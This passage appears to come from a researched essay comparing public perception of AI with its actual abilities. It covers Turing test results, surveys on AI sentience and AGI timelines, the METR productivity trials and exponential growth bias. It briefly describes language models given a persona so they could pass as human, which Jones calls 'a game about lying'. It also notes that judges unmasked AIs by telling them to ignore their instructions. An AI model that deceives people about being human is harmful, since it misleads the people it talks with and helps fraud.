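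Many experiments use a simpler two-party game, where the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. This is easier for the machine, because the judge has no real person to compare it with and may say "human" too readily. The machine's score also needs to be compared with the score real people get. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen found that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of two-party games, well short of the 66% for real people. In a three-party game, by contrast, a score of 50% means that the judges did no better than guessing. Judges in earlier three-party tests had picked out older language models more than 90% of the time.

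### The first pass

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported that two models passed the three-party game. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human competing against the AI. The interrogator chatted with the human and the AI on a split screen for up to five minutes. The researchers delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so its speed wouldn't give it away. The median conversation was eight messages long.

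Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. These basic instructions also included recent news and facts that the human players would know, such as what Prolific was paying them. In some games, the researchers also told GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

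The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI over the real person.

| AI | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Even the students, who could ask about campus lunch spots, usually chose it over a fellow student. Without the persona, the same model lost most of its games and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

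Llama's pass is less secure, because "passing" here means that the researchers failed to show that interrogators beat chance. Among the students, Llama with the persona won 49 of 108 games. The sampling error is about nine percentage points either way, so the students' true rate of picking out the person could be as high as 64%. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this weakness, since its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

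Interrogators mostly made small talk. They asked about things like the other player's day or job in 61% of games, and about opinions, emotions or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, though Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went, though some could say only that their choice felt right.

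Questions about human experiences, such as falling in love or feeling the wind, were among the least useful, probably because the models had read so much about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the AI to ignore its instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Not knowing something that any AI should know was also a good sign that a partner was human.

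Interrogators who knew more about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no more accurate than others. In the earlier study of GPT-4, knowledge and practice both helped. The newer models' replies may no longer contain the clues that experienced users look for, but this is a guess, because the games also differed.

To test whether more time would help interrogators, Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games in which 205 Prolific participants had to talk for the full 15 minutes instead of five. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. Llama had won 65% of its five-minute games on Prolific, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but the drop is small enough to be chance.

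### Other languages, groups and voices

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a language model. In 36 games, 47% of the judges' final answers were right, 44% were wrong, and the rest were undecided. The model met the researchers' preset standard for passing, but the result is imprecise because there were so few games. Even if judges were typically right 60% of the time when they reached a verdict, they would do this badly in about one in five experiments of this size.

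*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where everyone was both a player and a judge. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people. A group discussion is closer to how people meet strangers online, but this experiment was also small.

Machines have a harder time passing as human in speech than in typed chat. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to recorded dialogues and judged whether a machine was speaking. They were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% of the time when the dialogue was between a person and a machine. The date when AI "talks like a person" therefore depends on whether talking includes a voice. AI had reached that point in short typed chats by early 2025, but had not reached it in speech when the study came out in February 2026.

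### What a pass shows

A model that passes the test can stand in for a stranger in a short typed conversation, which is enough to be useful to a fraudster. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. The experiment may understate the risk, because its interrogators knew that one of their two partners was an AI and were trying to identify it, whereas someone chatting on a dating site usually isn't looking for one.

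Whether passing shows intelligence is much more doubtful. Turing argued that if we can't tell the machine from the person, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. The usual objection is that people are poor judges because they see minds in very simple programs. ELIZA's 23% is weaker support for this objection than it seems. ELIZA, a set of hand-written rules from the 1960s, did as well as GPT-4o, but many of the people who chose it did so because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI, rather than because it seemed more intelligent.

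The persona raises a similar doubt, because it doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more intelligent. This suggests that slang and a shy manner accounted for much of its success. Jones and Bergen reply that such tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model has to seem more human than the real person beside it, not just plausible. This is only partly convincing, since interrogators who judge mainly by style could still choose the model over a real person. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

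The paper's preferred interpretation is that the test measures how well each player matches the interrogator's idea of a person and differs from their idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can seem more human than a human. It also means that a model can pass now and fail later without changing. If people come to associate slang and lower-case typing with chatbots, the persona that won in 2025 will start to lose.

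Passing the test is even weaker evidence of feelings. The philosopher John Searle objected that the test observes behaviour and doesn't measure understanding or consciousness, and *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* repeats his objection. Jones and Bergen don't claim that the test measures either.

### When the public expects a thinking machine

The main record of what Americans think about AI minds is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute began in 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) combined its 2021 wave with two from 2023, totaling 3,500 responses. Respondents rated existing AI higher for thinking than for feeling, and rated its ability to think analytically higher in 2023 than in 2021.

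ChatGPT came out between the Sentience Institute's 2021 and 2023 surveys, but only nine of the 93 answers compared changed significantly. This gives some support to the view that people's perceptions of AI change only over several years, at least on questions about its mind.

The public expected powerful AI much sooner than researchers did. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, the median respondent expected AGI in two years (2025) and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five (2028). AI researchers surveyed that October gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

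Many Americans were probably guessing what the terms meant from the words alone. "General" may sound like a modest achievement, and a chatbot that will discuss anything could seem nearly there already. People who understood AGI as AI that matches skilled humans should not have expected it three years before human-level AI. They should also have expected some gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, unless they thought the first would lead to the second almost at once. The 22-year gap between the typical American's date for AGI and the typical researcher's later date for HLMI therefore does not show that the typical American had thought about AGI and expected it that much sooner.

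The two-year forecast for AGI has now reached its date. Whether it was right depends on the definition of AGI, and AI researchers disagree about whether AGI exists. About a fifth of those in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026 said it already does. The other two dates can't be checked until 2028.

### How many people think AI has feelings?

The share of people who attribute feelings to AI depends heavily on the answer options they are given. In an early survey, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 Americans how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. About two thirds gave it more than the lowest possible rating. That figure includes people who rated it only slightly above the lowest point, although it is often reported as the share who believe ChatGPT is conscious.

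Anthis and colleagues report that 18.8% of respondents to the 2023 AIMS survey said some existing AI was sentient. Only 10% said ChatGPT was, according to Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot, so some of those who said yes must have been thinking of another system, perhaps one they assumed a company was hiding.

The median AIMS respondent in 2023 expected sentient AI within five years, or by 2028. This median excludes respondents who thought sentient AI would never happen, so the date for the whole public would be later. The LEAP panel's dates for AGI are conditional in the same way.

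Sentience Institute ran a third wave of its survey in November and December 2024, with 1,099 adults recruited through the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 through Prolific. *AIMS Survey 2024* says the institute wanted to compare the two samples because much of the research on how people see AI minds relies on Prolific. Anyone comparing the 2024 answers with earlier ones should check which sample the 2024 answers come from.

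### Do researchers give later dates?

AI researchers and the public give almost the same dates for when AI will have feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having perceptions and feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from one's own viewpoint. As in the AI Impacts survey, some respondents gave probabilities and others gave years. The table shows the median answers.

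| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI already has subjective experience | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that it never will | 10% | 25% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The public's answers about when AI will have experiences conflict. People who gave probabilities put the chance at 60% by 2100, while people who gave years thought it would reach 90% by 2075. The second group couldn't answer "never", so someone who saw a 25% chance that AI will never have experiences couldn't give an accurate year when the chance would reach 90%. The probabilities are therefore more reliable.

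The public's average estimate of the chance that present AI systems have subjective experience was 16%, three times the median, because a minority thought it quite likely. That average fits reasonably well with the 19% who said yes in AIMS. But the median date for sentient AI in AIMS was 2028, while the even-odds year for subjective experience in this survey was 2050, although both surveyed representative samples of American adults less than two years apart. The different wording may account for some of the gap, as may the form of the question, since it's easy to say "five years" when nobody asks how sure you are. These dates are a weak basis for saying whether the public is ahead of the experts, because they differ by 22 years depending on the question.

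Specialists give similar dates. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 4.5% by 2025, 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The survey's definition was stricter, requiring a digital mind to be capable of roughly as much well-being or suffering as a typical human.

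Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The agreement on 2050 is also weak evidence because there is no accepted test for feelings, so nobody can check such forecasts and learn from the errors. All three groups may have chosen 2050 because it is a round number that sounds neither imminent nor remote.

### Thinking and feeling

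Caviola and Saad report that 89% of the specialists judged digital minds, meaning machines that can feel, unlikely to arrive before AGI. Some may have been confident that AGI was close but unsure about consciousness, so the result doesn't show that they thought AI must be generally intelligent before it can feel.

The public ties ability to subjective experience more closely than AI researchers do. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No ability on the list seemed to most AI researchers to require it. If an AI writes a complex book that readers admire, a researcher can praise the book and still think the AI feels nothing, but someone who shares the public's view has to conclude that the AI has experiences or deny that it really wrote such a book. More capable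 AI could therefore change what the public believes about AI's feelings, even if nobody learns anything new about consciousness.

People who come to believe that AI has subjective experience may also fear it more, even if its abilities stay the same. In the same survey, 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

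If AI does gain feelings, people may not notice. The median researcher and the median member of the public both gave a 60% chance that we would be able to tell. The specialists expected a substantial part of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one, but they also expected deep disagreement. AI systems' statements about themselves won't settle the question, because some systems may claim experiences they don't have and others may deny experiences they do have. Researchers can record when people come to believe that AI has feelings, but they can't compare that date with when it actually gained them, as they can for the ability to talk like a person.

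## Why might public perception run ahead of capability?

People may credit AI with abilities it lacks because they judge it as they would a person and mostly see it at its best. Using AI every day doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed it down. But most of the evidence concerns specialists or older models, and few researchers have measured how much such errors shift public opinion.

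### From one good answer to general ability

Brooks (2017) thinks many false beliefs about AI arise because we see a system do one thing well (performance) and infer a wider ability (competence). This inference usually works for people because we know which of their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can tell you that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park also knows what shape a Frisbee is and whether a baby could play. In 2017, programs could label the photo but couldn't answer the other questions. A version of the essay appeared in MIT Technology Review the next month as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

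Vocabulary makes it easier to overestimate what an AI system can do. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, borrowed Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words like "think" that carry many meanings. A headline writer can use "learned" for both a program and a child that play chess, though the two did very different things.

Brooks's examples are now out of date. Chatbots can answer the Frisbee questions. He wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, but by 2026 AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, by the company's own count. Inferring general ability from one performance is a smaller mistake when the system is more general.

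*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a different question with a model's answer and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects from law to arithmetic.

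For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When they did revise their estimate, they seemed to reason much as they would about a person. A wrong answer about chemistry made them doubt the model on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom didn't change what they expected of its arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these revisions, and it put the chance of one at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Visible mistakes may therefore change minds more often than successes do, which should limit some exaggerated beliefs.

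Models often fail where a person wouldn't. Llama-2, a model from 2023, solved an economics problem but got a simple sum wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but failed to tell which of two short scenarios described something clearly morally wrong.

A better model can produce worse results if users overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees that the first is limited asks it ten arithmetic questions and gets ten right answers. The same user assumes the second can do all of mathematics, asks it ten questions of each of the three kinds, and gets ten wrong answers out of 30.

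Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here, y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the probability people assign to the model being correct, and α is how many times as much a wrong answer counts as a right one. Someone who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure has an α of 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally, but lowest, at 0.379, when α was 99. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes count heavily.

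The results support only a weaker conclusion, that people couldn't reliably tell from one answer where any of these models would fail. The top score at the 99% setting was only 0.392, for Alpaca, a much less capable model. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so GPT-4's score and Alpaca's both mean that people would have given the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. GPT-4 also gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The gap between the two models is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it may be due to chance. All eight models are now obsolete, and real users see far more than one answer.

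### Hard for people, easy for machines

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer do well at draughts or an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people inherit these skills so well developed that they hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people are worse at it and consider it hard. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

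Humanoid robots are a current example. Some can somersault, which few adults can do. But in mid-2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. The Arizona Daily Star quotes him as saying that children of three or four can do this without damaging the house, and that by four they can open doors with unfamiliar handles. He calls the acrobatics "humanoid robot theater". Brooks has a stake in this argument because his company makes a different kind of robot, but he also has relevant experience, having co-founded another company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

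Someone who watches a robot do a somersault and judges it as they would a person will assume it can easily cross a living room. The same reasoning misleads people about driverless taxis. A Waymo car can drive itself across San Francisco, but if a passenger leaves a door open, a gig worker has to come and shut it. The car lacks an arm here rather than intelligence, but the taxi service still needs the worker.

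The paradox describes a tendency, and the list of things that people find easy but machines can't do keeps getting shorter. It can also lead people to underestimate AI. Someone who sees a robot fail to open a door makes the same mistake in reverse if they conclude that AI can't be much good at breaking into computers.

### Programmers who misjudged their tools

People who use AI at work see far more evidence of what it can do than a single answer or video provides, so they might judge it better. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

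The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic models that were among the best available between February and June 2025. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and collected recordings of their screens. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result and paid them more for accurate predictions.

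| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the developers expected to need 46 minutes with it, needed 71, and afterwards believed they had needed 48.

The developers reported their own times for each task, so their records contradicted their overall impression. They misjudged the effect of AI specifically, since their forecasts of how long tasks would take were fairly informative, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

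The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. It's less clear why they felt faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may seem quicker, but Becker and colleagues couldn't establish that developers were trading speed for ease.

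The slowdown doesn't apply to programming in general. These developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the projects had strict standards that nobody had fully written down. In a study of 96 Google engineers, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that engineers did a complex task about 21% faster with AI, though the estimate was imprecise. An earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite found a 56% speed-up when people wrote a very basic web server.

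### What the follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

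Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

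METR now thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, so the first trial no longer fairly describes current tools. The second trial can't show whether developers still overestimate the benefit, because it lacks a reliable estimate of the speed-up to compare with their beliefs.

Technical workers' estimates of how much AI helps them have grown. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The two measures can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but adds little to the project.

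A threefold speed-up cuts the time spent on a task by 67%, while the larger estimate from METR's second trial was a cut of 18%. Differences in people and tasks, along with the trial's bias, could explain much of that gap. METR found better evidence of exaggeration in individual answers. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could examine the published work of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

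The people in these studies were judging their own productivity, so the results are only weak evidence of whether the public overrates the dangers of AI. But they do weaken the assumption that exaggerated beliefs will fade as people gain experience with AI.

### What the public gets to see

Most people learn what AI can do partly from news reports and clips that others have chosen to share. This suggests that the public bases its expectations on the best output it has seen, not on typical output. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at a difficult job one time in ten, and users post half of their successes but only 2% of their failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and 18 failures appear online, so the agent seems to succeed 74% of the time. When a later model can do that job reliably, people stop posting about it and share something rarer, so expectations stay ahead of what AI can typically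 do.

The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. AI's ridiculous mistakes also spread well, and people can now try a chatbot themselves. If Andrej Karpathy is right that many people judge AI by a single session with a free version, that experience may make them expect too little of AI.

Filmed demonstrations have a similar problem, because viewers can't see what the film-makers left out. Brooks says the "homes" in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. A 2019 film by a car manufacturer and a robot company showed a humanoid carrying a parcel from a van to a front step, passing one electric scooter and climbing three steps on the way. Seven years later, Brooks thinks engineers are not much closer to making even this work in practice.

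*AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter by a panel that Brooks chaired, discusses a study of public perceptions of AI over 30 years, published by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz in 2017, before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009 and that press coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though concern about losing control of AI was also growing. The optimistic coverage doesn't necessarily show that perception ran ahead of capability, because hopeful stories aren't always exaggerated and AI did improve quickly after 2009.

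Brooks complains that researchers may describe a result carefully, but press offices and then newspapers drop the details. Even accurate reporting can mislead, because the word "AI" covers very different things. The panel's chapter borrows a comparison from Narayanan and Kapoor, who imagine a language whose only word for bicycles, container ships and rockets is "vehicle". A reader told that vehicles can now reach the Moon might overestimate what a bicycle can do.

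Company leaders add to the confusion by making promises they later fail to keep, and other people may act on those promises. In the chapter's example, social scientists studied new occupations for truck drivers who were expected to lose their jobs to self-driving trucks, but the trucks did not arrive when predicted.

In a survey of AI researchers that accompanied the chapter, 79% disagreed that current perceptions of AI match reality. Brooks's panel took this to mean that people overrate AI, but researchers who thought the public underrated it would also have disagreed. Only about a third of those surveyed chose to answer the questions on this topic, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to do so.

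Fiction may affect what people fear. Brooks argues that films usually add one invention to an otherwise familiar world. In *Blade Runner*, a detective telephones an almost perfect artificial human from a coin-operated payphone. Such films make it easy to imagine a superintelligence arriving overnight in a society that has never dealt with anything like it. Brooks expects people to meet many weaker and merely annoying machines first, and to adapt as they go. The payphone is a good example, but he offers no evidence that people get their beliefs from films, and they may watch films about dangerous machines because they were already worried.

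### Test scores and messy work

Unlike most benchmark problems, real tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge, and a colleague has to accept the result. Becker and colleagues therefore took the slowdown in their trial as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than its benchmark scores suggest.

They also had preliminary results from AI agents working alone on several of the same projects. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work would pass an automatic test of whether the code works, but the project's reviewers would send it back. Ramez Naam's more recent comparison of METR's trend with results on staff requests at OpenAI and Google also suggests a large gap.

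Benchmarks can also understate capability, as SWE-bench Verified did because of its faulty tests. Messy real-world conditions don't always protect us either, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's real systems. Such conditions are less of an obstacle to an attacker who can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

### Can an early alarm be right?

People who think AI is already dangerous may be wrong about the present but right about where it's heading. Brooks quotes the futurist Roy Amara's rule that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS. The first satellites went up in 1978 to help the American military place bombs accurately, but the military didn't use the system in war until 1991, and the programme was nearly cancelled several times. GPS now helps to synchronise the American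 power grid.

Brooks thinks AI will probably follow the same pattern, so he disagrees with more alarmed observers mainly about dates. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people get dates badly wrong because they jump between time scales. A new research idea, for example, takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

How much a wrong date matters depends on how long preparation takes. If hospitals need ten years to replace their insecure software, a warning ten years before AI can exploit it is just in time. But a truck driver who retrained in 2017 because of a forecast of imminent automation may have given up years of better pay.

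Extrapolating a trend can also get the direction wrong. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. At that rate, the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPod in 2017 held 128 gigabytes, less than the 2007 model, because buyers could already carry all their music and had stopped asking for more storage. A trend needs a reason to continue, although AI may not run out of demand as iPod storage did.

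People can also use "right direction, wrong date" to excuse a failed forecast indefinitely. Someone who predicts disaster without a date can't be proved wrong, and Brooks makes a similar complaint about people who attribute unlimited powers to future AI. Sceptics can be premature as well. The consultancy Gartner judged in November 2024 that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak, and AI then improved faster than most forecasters expected.

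### Telling foresight from overestimation

Researchers would need to ask about present and future AI separately to tell foresight from overestimation. A person who predicted in 2023 that AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics by 2027 made a good forecast if OpenAI's claimed 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem holds. Anyone who believed in 2023 that AI could already solve such problems was wrong whether or not the proof holds. The public's very early dates for AGI are hard to score because the term is so loosely defined.

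Foresight should also distinguish the abilities AI gains early from those it gains late. Expecting AI to master mathematics long before housework showed some understanding of the technology. Someone who expected both by 2026 was right about mathematics only because they expected AI to master everything by then.

Researchers could test how much selected demonstrations matter by showing one group an agent's most impressive runs and another group a random sample. They would then ask both groups what the agent can do today and when it will become reliable. If only the first group overestimated the agent's current success rate, the selection would be the cause. If both groups still gave the same early date for reliability, something other than the impressive runs would have to explain their forecasts.

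METR hopes to survey its respondents again. The median respondent said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. With a repeat survey, METR could compare that forecast with what respondents believe next year, but testing whether their beliefs are accurate requires a trial in which some people work without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, because the more useful people think AI is, the harder it is to find people willing to work without it.

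## Why might public perception fall behind capability?

People may underrate AI because they expect steady improvement when its abilities are doubling repeatedly, because they dislike where the trend leads, or because nobody around them seems worried. Many have never used a leading system, and some stop counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine has managed it. Psychologists have good evidence that people underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. The evidence that this makes the public slow to anticipate AI progress is weaker, since ordinary Americans have tended to expect human-level AI at least as early as experts do.

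### Doubling and straight lines

Suppose the longest task that AI can complete takes a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. In two years, it will double six times and reach 64 hours. Someone who expects the length to keep growing by half an hour every four months, as it did over the past four months, will predict only four hours.

| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line |
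|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 4 hours |

After four months the two forecasts differ by only half an hour, so the person has little reason to notice the mistake. The mistake looks worse when the forecast is a date, because on the straight line AI needs 42 years to reach 64 hours.

People tend to underestimate repeated doubling. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s. One of the most cited early experiments, by Wagenaar and Sagaria, had design flaws that hundreds of later researchers overlooked. But newer experiments have also found the bias, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that it occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

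People underestimate exponential growth less when they are told the doubling time instead of the growth rate. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which people predicted the final value of a quantity that grows to about one million. When they were told it grows by 26% a day, about 90% guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When they were told it doubles every three days, which is the same rate, 67% guessed too low, and the median guess was 256,000. METR already reports its trend in task length as a doubling time, which should make it easier to grasp.

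A short explanation can also help. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues told some Americans that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. Their paper, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, reports that this changed people's guesses about the virus's spread. But newspapers printed case counts every day, and AI has no equally familiar count.

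People also underestimate how much unexpected events can speed up a trend, more than they underestimate how much such events can slow it down, according to *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* (2024). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI progress sped up in 2024, and specialists had been underestimating it even before then.

All this concerns forecasts, but the public date depends on what people think AI can do now. Exponential growth bias makes people underestimate current AI only if they infer its abilities from something they saw long ago. In the example, someone who checks every four months and assumes the last increase will repeat expects 48 hours at the end instead of 64, so they are less than two months behind. Someone who last checked two years ago and expects four hours is 16 months behind. If the bias causes the lag, the lag should grow slowly between checks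 and shrink suddenly when people check again.

### What people make of AI's growth

In his doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), the business researcher Nathan Meikle tested whether the bias affects how people see AI. He reported six studies of Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. In September 2017 he asked 213 of them when computers or robots would be able to do each of twelve tasks, or when the machines had first done it. The table shows seven of the twelve.

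| Task | Median answer | Answered "never" | Status in 2017, according to Meikle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a person at matching images | 2020 | 10% | Done in 2015 |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2020 | 7% | Done in 2017 |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 5% | Done in 2017 |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 15% | Done in 2016 |
| Write programs comparable to people's | 2030 | 15% | Open to judgement |
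| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Never | 52% | Not done |
| Found a religion | Never | 73% | Not done |

More than half of the participants thought all four completed tasks were still in the future, which is fairly direct evidence that public perception lagged behind capability. But the lag was modest for three of the tasks, and Meikle's completion dates may be wrong. His main example for cancer was a television report in which IBM's Watson had mostly suggested the same treatments as doctors. Suggesting treatments is a different task from identifying cancer, and a television report is weak evidence that a system works, so some participants may have had good reason to doubt AI.

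Meikle also expected the public to forecast later dates than experts, but it forecast earlier ones. He asked 388 people two questions from older expert surveys. Their median date for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person was 2040, compared with the experts' 2045. Their median date for a machine passing an hour-long Turing test was 2030, compared with the experts' 2040. So Americans in 2017 could be unaware of what AI had already done and still expect it to match people sooner than specialists did. They probably weren't extrapolating a curve, which would explain why a bias in extrapolation didn't make their dates late.

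The same kind of participant was very bad at extrapolating when Meikle directly asked them to do it. He asked 455 people to imagine a bank deposit of $1 and guess, without calculating, its value after 20 and 40 years. At 10% growth a year, 61% guessed too low for year 20. At 50% growth a year, the deposit reaches about $3,325 in 20 years, and nearly 98% guessed too low. Their median error implies a typical guess of about $40.

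### Rejecting one's own conclusion

In the most interesting of the studies, Meikle let 802 people choose their own assumptions. They first said whether humans or computers were more intelligent, and whether by a factor of a hundred, a thousand or a million. Then they chose how fast computers gain intelligence, from 1% to 250% a year. Meikle calculated what followed over 50 years and asked how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7. For example, someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent, and that computers improve by 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years:

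1.5⁵⁰ / 1,000 ≈ 600,000

Half of the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Average agreement was 4.54 when the questions were about computers overtaking chimpanzees and 4.29 when they were about humans. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the averages were 4.89 and 4.31. Meikle attributes the difference to motivated reasoning, or reaching the conclusion one prefers.

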